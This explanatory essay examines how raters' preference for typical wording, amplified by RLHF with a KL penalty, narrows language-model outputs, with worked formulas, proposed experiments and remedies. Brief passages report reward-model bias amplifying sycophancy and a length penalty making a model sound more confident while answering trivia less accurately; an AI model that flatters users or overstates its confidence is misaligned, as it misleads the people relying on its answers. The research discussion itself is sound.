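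These programs may have learned to reward typicality as a stand-in for quality because typical pictures were usually better in the choices they were trained on. A reward model for text could become biased toward typical text in the same way, even if its human raters had chosen purely on quality.

The picture study can't show whether people prefer the typical option when both are equally correct, because one picture in each pair was wrong. It is strong evidence against a preference so powerful that people overlook visible errors, but it doesn't rule out a mild one that decides close cases. The participants also judged how well the pictures matched the request, while HelpSteer's raters judged overall helpfulness.

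### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would change the wording of answers and measure their quality by results. The models' unusual stories kept breaking down, so skilled writers could instead produce a conventional and an unusual version of each answer, with the same facts and about the same length. The two versions should differ in log-probability by at least 0.6 nats per token under two base models, about one standard deviation in the matched HelpSteer pairs.

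If a model does the rewriting, both versions should be rewrites, because raters might simply prefer an untouched original. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites.

Rewriting can still change quality by accident. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes raters who compared outputs before and after researchers reversed which one was longer. If the better output wins 67 percent of the time when it is longer and, say, 57 percent when it is shorter, a simple calculation assigns 5 points to length and 12 to quality. But this calculation doesn't isolate a bias. The researchers warn that longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and that rewriting may have changed more than length.

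The new experiment should therefore measure how well other people do when they use each answer. They might assemble a shelf from the instructions or take a test after reading an explanation. The main comparison would use pairs whose typical and unusual versions led to equally good results. The experiment should also include pairs in which one version clearly did better, sometimes the typical one and sometimes the unusual one, to check that raters can recognise quality at all. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a similar check for length, in which some answers are padded with filler and others are cut short, to distinguish a preference for length itself from a preference for completeness.

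Raters would be randomly assigned to different conditions. Some would have time and a way to check the answers, and others would have neither. Among those who couldn't check, some would learn that a bad answer could seriously harm the user, and others that a panel had already removed all the bad answers. The table shows how often the typical version should win in the pairs with equal results.

| Explanation | Easy to check | Hard to check | Hard to check, serious harm possible | Hard to check, bad answers removed |
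| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters respond only to quality they can see | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Raters expect unusual answers to be worse on average | 50% | above 50% | no further rise | closer to 50% |
| Raters are cautious | 50% | above 50% | higher still | closer to 50% |
| Raters like what is easy to read | above 50% | above 50% | no further rise | no fall |

The first row covers the case where the objection to α is entirely right, and raters were responding only to real differences that nobody had scored. In practice, several explanations may be partly true, and raters who check carefully may rely less on ease of reading. Changes between conditions would therefore be more informative than any single percentage.

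If typical versions really win 59 percent of the time, the experiment would need about 320 independent comparisons in one condition to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 55 percent win rate with the same probability would take about 1,050. Comparisons of the same pair by many raters aren't fully independent, so most comparisons should use different pairs.

This design suits instructions and explanations because their results appear within minutes. It doesn't suit eulogies, because families rarely say what they thought of them, and no family can hear two versions without knowing it is taking part in a test.

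## What many safe choices do to a model's answers

Suppose twenty people at one company each ask a model for a line to put on a condolence card for the same colleague, and nearly all of them get "So sorry for your loss". A rater could sensibly prefer that line for any one card, but the colleague will read it in nearly all twenty. The size of this collective harm depends on how much training magnifies raters' slight preference for typical lines.

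### How a slight lean becomes a dominant answer

When engineers penalise a model for moving away from the base model, training tries to maximise the average of

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for an answer y, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, π(y) is its probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The expression must therefore have the same value for every answer, and rearranging it gives

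π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Zhang and colleagues split the reward into true quality, q(y), and the raters' preference for typical text, α × ln π₀(y). The second part contributes a factor of e^(α ln π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y)^(α/β). So the trained model's probabilities are

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β)

If two answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for both, so only the power matters. The table starts from two equally good notes, one of which the base model would write 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent.

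| Power (1 + α/β) | Share of the commoner note | Cards out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (raters ignore typicality) | 60% | 12 |
| 2 (α equals β) | 69% | 14 |
| 5 (α is four times β) | 88% | 18 |

The concentration can be greater when there are more alternatives. Suppose a base model tells one joke 19 percent of the time and nine equally funny ones 9 percent of the time each. Raising these probabilities to the power of 5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 increases the first joke's share to 82 percent.

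An unusual answer can still become as likely as a common one if it is better by (α + β) times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. In the earlier example, "loss" was 9,000 times as probable as "Sundays". With a β of 0.1 and no preference for typicality, the Sundays note would have to be good enough to win 71 percent of votes against "loss". If α is also 0.1, it would have to be good enough for 86 percent of votes from raters who judged only quality.

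The published α of 0.57 is a per-token figure, so it can't be used directly in this formula. With a β of 0.1, using 0.57 would give a power of 6.7, but the equivalent α for 100-token answers is 0.0057, which gives a power of only 1.06.

That small power can still matter, because long answers differ enormously in total probability. If two answers differ by 0.6 nats per token, about one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs, the raters' preference for typical text multiplies the odds of the more typical one by about 31. This assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the preference is equally strong for answers unlike those the raters saw. Engineers often stop training before then, so the real effect is probably smaller.

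Without the penalty, the optimum is more extreme. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that raters prefer 51 and 49 percent of the time. A model that maximises reward alone would always give the first, so a very mild preference for the safer answer could remove the other completely.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training a model with typicality as the whole reward. The reward is the base model's log-probability, with no penalty, so the optimum is the most probable text. This training was highly unstable. However, sharpening the probabilities only when the model generates its answers could compete with training on task rewards, so concentrating probability on likely text isn't always harmful.

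Making many safe choices may do no harm when a user needs one good answer and never sees anyone else's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, acknowledge a case for caring only about the best output in translation and summarisation. They add that a model with a full range of probabilities can indicate how uncertain it is, unlike one that always gives the same answer.

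### Narrowing without any raters

The formula shows what a preference for typical text would do, but other parts of training also make answers more alike. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models of different sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled features such as the setting and the main character's name. Stories grew more varied with model size among base models but less varied among instruction-tuned models.

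Springer and colleagues also trained models only on example answers, with no preference pairs. The more examples they used, the less varied the models' stories became. They think that the examples cover a narrow range of subjects and that larger models copy this range more closely. The drop in variety fits Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that nearly all the fall in surprise came before their models learned from preference pairs.

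Their remedy separates choosing what a story is about from writing it. The base model learns to produce a short description before each document. Later training teaches the model to write a good answer from a description, without changing how it chooses the description. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85 percent of the gap in variety between the base model and the ordinary fine-tuned one. If narrow examples cause most of the sameness in a particular model, making its raters less cautious would do little to restore variety.

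### Counting the same evidence twice

Korbak and colleagues interpret the training formula as Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the prior, which is what one believes before seeing new evidence, and the reward supplies the evidence. Multiplying the two is sound if the reward adds something the prior didn't already contain.

A rater who prefers a phrase because it is common adds no independent evidence. Suppose the base model writes "loss" 60 percent of the time and an alternative 40 percent. A rater who knows only how common the two are might choose them in the same proportions. With a β of 1, training multiplies 0.6 by 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.4, and after rescaling, "loss" ends up with 69 percent. The model becomes more confident, as if two people had judged separately, although training has counted the same information twice.

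This double counting follows from the formula, though Korbak and colleagues don't discuss raters who favour common text. Xiao and colleagues make the broader criticism that the penalty passes on the base model's leanings even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. For example, if 70 percent of people prefer apples to oranges and the base model chooses apples 80 percent of the time, a β of 1 produces a model that chooses apples 90 percent of the time.

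A rater can have good reasons to prefer typical answers. If she marks down an odd drug dose because an error could kill someone, she is considering harm, which the base model's probabilities don't measure. If she prefers typical answers because she finds them clearer, her reading has also added information. She double counts only to the extent that she treats commonness itself as evidence of quality, and α doesn't isolate that part of her preference.

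The base model's probabilities are also a strange prior for quality, because they reflect how often people write something, and people often write bad apologies. Engineers use the penalty partly to keep text coherent, so some preference for common wording would still be useful even if it didn't help identify the better note.

Xiao and colleagues propose a method, preference matching, that stops counting the base model's preferences. It replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, so that the model gives answers in the proportions that the reward model implies. The basic version made one small model's text extremely unpredictable, probably because it didn't exclude meaningless answers. They therefore applied matching only to answers that the reference model gave a high enough probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences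 by 29 percent in one model and 41 percent in another.

A note as improbable as the Sundays one might fall below the threshold and gain nothing. Matching would also reproduce any excessive caution in the ratings. It is the wrong goal for factual questions, since a model shouldn't give a false dose 10 percent of the time just because 10 percent of raters preferred it.

### When a wide spread is worth having

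A user who can ask for several answers and keep the best one benefits from variation in quality. The following table uses the earlier invented figures, in which typical answers average 6 with a standard deviation of 1 and unusual ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. In this example, quality follows a bell curve, the answers are independent, and the user always recognises the best one.

| Number of answers (n) | Best typical answer, on average | Best unusual answer, on average |
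| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 6.85 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 7.06 |
| 10 | 7.54 | 8.08 |

When someone compares four or more answers and picks the best, unusual answers give a better result than conventional ones, even though they are worse on average. So a preference for conventional answers that suits someone who takes the first answer can hurt someone who compares ten.

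Unusual answers can still be the better choice when the user judges them imperfectly, but he needs to see more of them. With perfect judgment, he needs at least four. If his impressions have a standard error of 2, he needs five, and with a standard error of 4, he needs ten. If he can't judge them at all, seeing more answers doesn't help, and he should ask for a typical one.

The cautious rater's best reply is that someone who asks a model how to treat a burn may take the first answer because he needs it now, and even with ten answers he couldn't tell which was right. The first row applies to him, and there typical answers are a full point better.

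The developer could generate several answers and choose one for him, but a reward model trained on cautious ratings would be a poor way to choose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats training with a penalty and choosing the best of several samples as two ways of favouring high-reward answers. If a trait is over-represented among those answers, stronger selection makes it more common. Choosing the best of ten with such a reward model could therefore add to the preference for typical text. A program's tests don't have this problem, since an unusual solution can pass them if it works.

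Generating more answers also helps little if they are nearly the same. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make repeated answers differ by training a model on four varied, correct solutions to each problem. They also added small random changes to the model's internal representation of certain tokens, so that different changes would lead to different solutions.

With 64 attempts per problem, this model solved 79.0 percent of a set of mathematics problems at least once, compared with 76.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 95.1 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 93.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are modest. A problem also counts as solved if any attempt is correct, which helps a user only if the user or a program can find that attempt.

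### Conventions that models helped to write

When language models repeat a phrase, they add largely untested copies of it to the text we use to judge how common it is. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages open to automated collection contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

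The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages and used two programs that detect model-written text. Because these programs make mistakes, they adjusted for error rates measured on labelled texts and on pages collected before 2022, when there was presumably little model-written text. The estimate still depends on those error rates holding for newer models and writers.

Text written or edited by models has grown unevenly. It appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and on 11.6 percent of pages on the most connected ones. A base model trained mainly on well-connected sites would therefore have less of it in its training data.

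This could make a phrase more common without any further test of its quality. Suppose people write "sorry for your loss" in 60 percent of condolence messages, and a trained model writes it in 88 percent. If the model writes 24 percent of all messages, the phrase's overall share rises to 67 percent. A new base model that learned this share and went through the same training, with a power of 5, would write the phrase 97 percent of the time. In the earlier filter model, the phrase would seem to have survived more rounds of use, although the later rounds only copied the earlier ones.

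People can still test a model's phrases by deciding which to keep. Someone who reads a draft, cuts "I hope this message finds you well" and leaves the rest has made a judgment, though a weaker one than if she had considered several wordings. Visokay and colleagues count generated and edited text together, so we can't tell from their figure how much of it anyone checked.

Changes in vocabulary suggest that people are also picking up models' habits. Researchers can identify the words a model overuses by having it continue a text that a person wrote and comparing its words with the person's. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) uses a version of this method with GPT-4.1 to study news writing. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), "delve", "meticulous" and other words that ChatGPT overuses became abruptly more common in about 740,000 hours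 of podcasts after ChatGPT's release, and researchers attributed the rise to the model using a statistical comparison.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious about the cause. It reports that unscripted speech has shifted moderately toward only some of the words models prefer, and points out that nobody can observe how people would have spoken without the models. To establish the cause, researchers would have to follow speakers for years and record how much model-written text they read.

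The shift is also small by some measures. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that just over a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in scientific papers changed in frequency. But most distinct words in a collection that large are probably very rare, and the declining words include common ones like "good" and "happen". The effect was strongest in computer science and practically absent in mathematics.

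*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* traces the overuse of such words to learning from human feedback. This complicates the claim that raters simply favour common wording, since that preference alone would hardly replace "good" with "underscore". Raters may have liked words that sounded careful or learned, and training then made those words common. The words will be more typical under a later base model, and raters who trust familiar wording will have more reason to choose them, although few people have tested whether they help a reader.

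### Remedies and their assumptions

Engineers could estimate the typicality weight and subtract it from the reward, which would return the power to 1. This assumes the whole weight is bias. If 0.3 of a measured 0.57 reflects clearer writing, as in the earlier example, subtracting the full 0.57 would penalise clarity.

Ferrara and colleagues' method for removing a declared bias has a similar setting, which keeps the trained model's use of a feature at the reference model's rate. In a test with artificial raters who favoured certain names, ordinary training raised the favoured feature's probability from about one half to 0.96, and their method removed 81 to 95 percent of the rise. But they had built that bias into the votes and knew that it had nothing to do with quality. When votes favoured two features and the researchers declared only one, the method left the undeclared bias in place and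 removed only part of the declared one.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but they sounded more confident and were less often correct on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty caused neither the added confidence nor the drop in accuracy. A penalty for typical wording might similarly produce strained metaphors or confident, novel claims.

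Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked, moved the problem elsewhere or went too far. This is true even if researchers know the real quality of every answer in the set. To find out, they have to examine what the newly trained model writes and measure several traits at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to confirm that it worked.

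Another remedy is to ask raters how sure they are. In the estimation example with a noise of 2, caution widens the typical answer's lead from 0.2 to 0.6 points, but the rater reports only that she prefers that answer. If she reported her estimates and her uncertainty separately, the engineers could decide how much caution to apply. They could ignore the uncertainty for a list of jokes and weigh it heavily for medical advice, or send the pair to a specialist.

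This works only if raters know when they are likely to be wrong, but people can be sure of a familiar error, as in the Philadelphia question. Detailed answers also take longer to collect.

Engineers could also vary the amount of caution by task. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a model with two modes. The standard mode gives one answer, which suits a question such as when Albert Einstein was born. In the diverse mode, the model answers the same request under several numbered roles, and training rewards each role for differing from the others. When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original model named 18 different shades and the trained one named 40.

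An answer earns the reward for being different only if it passes a quality threshold. For each request, the researchers set the threshold somewhat above the lowest score among five answers from the original model. This limits very poor answers while leaving room for a wide spread in quality above the threshold, which a user needs when choosing from several drafts. The added variety didn't reduce the model's general ability, as its average score on seven tests rose by 10.3 percentage points.

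The method assumes that someone can tell which mode a request needs. A person who asks for ideas about a persistent headache may want several possibilities but also needs the dangerous ones handled with care. The threshold also depends on a reward model's score. For the condolence card, the diverse mode could offer six lines to a sender who knows how the colleague spent his Sundays. But if the reward model learned from raters who knew nothing about the family, it might score the line about his Sundays below the threshold, and training would not reward the model for how different that line is.
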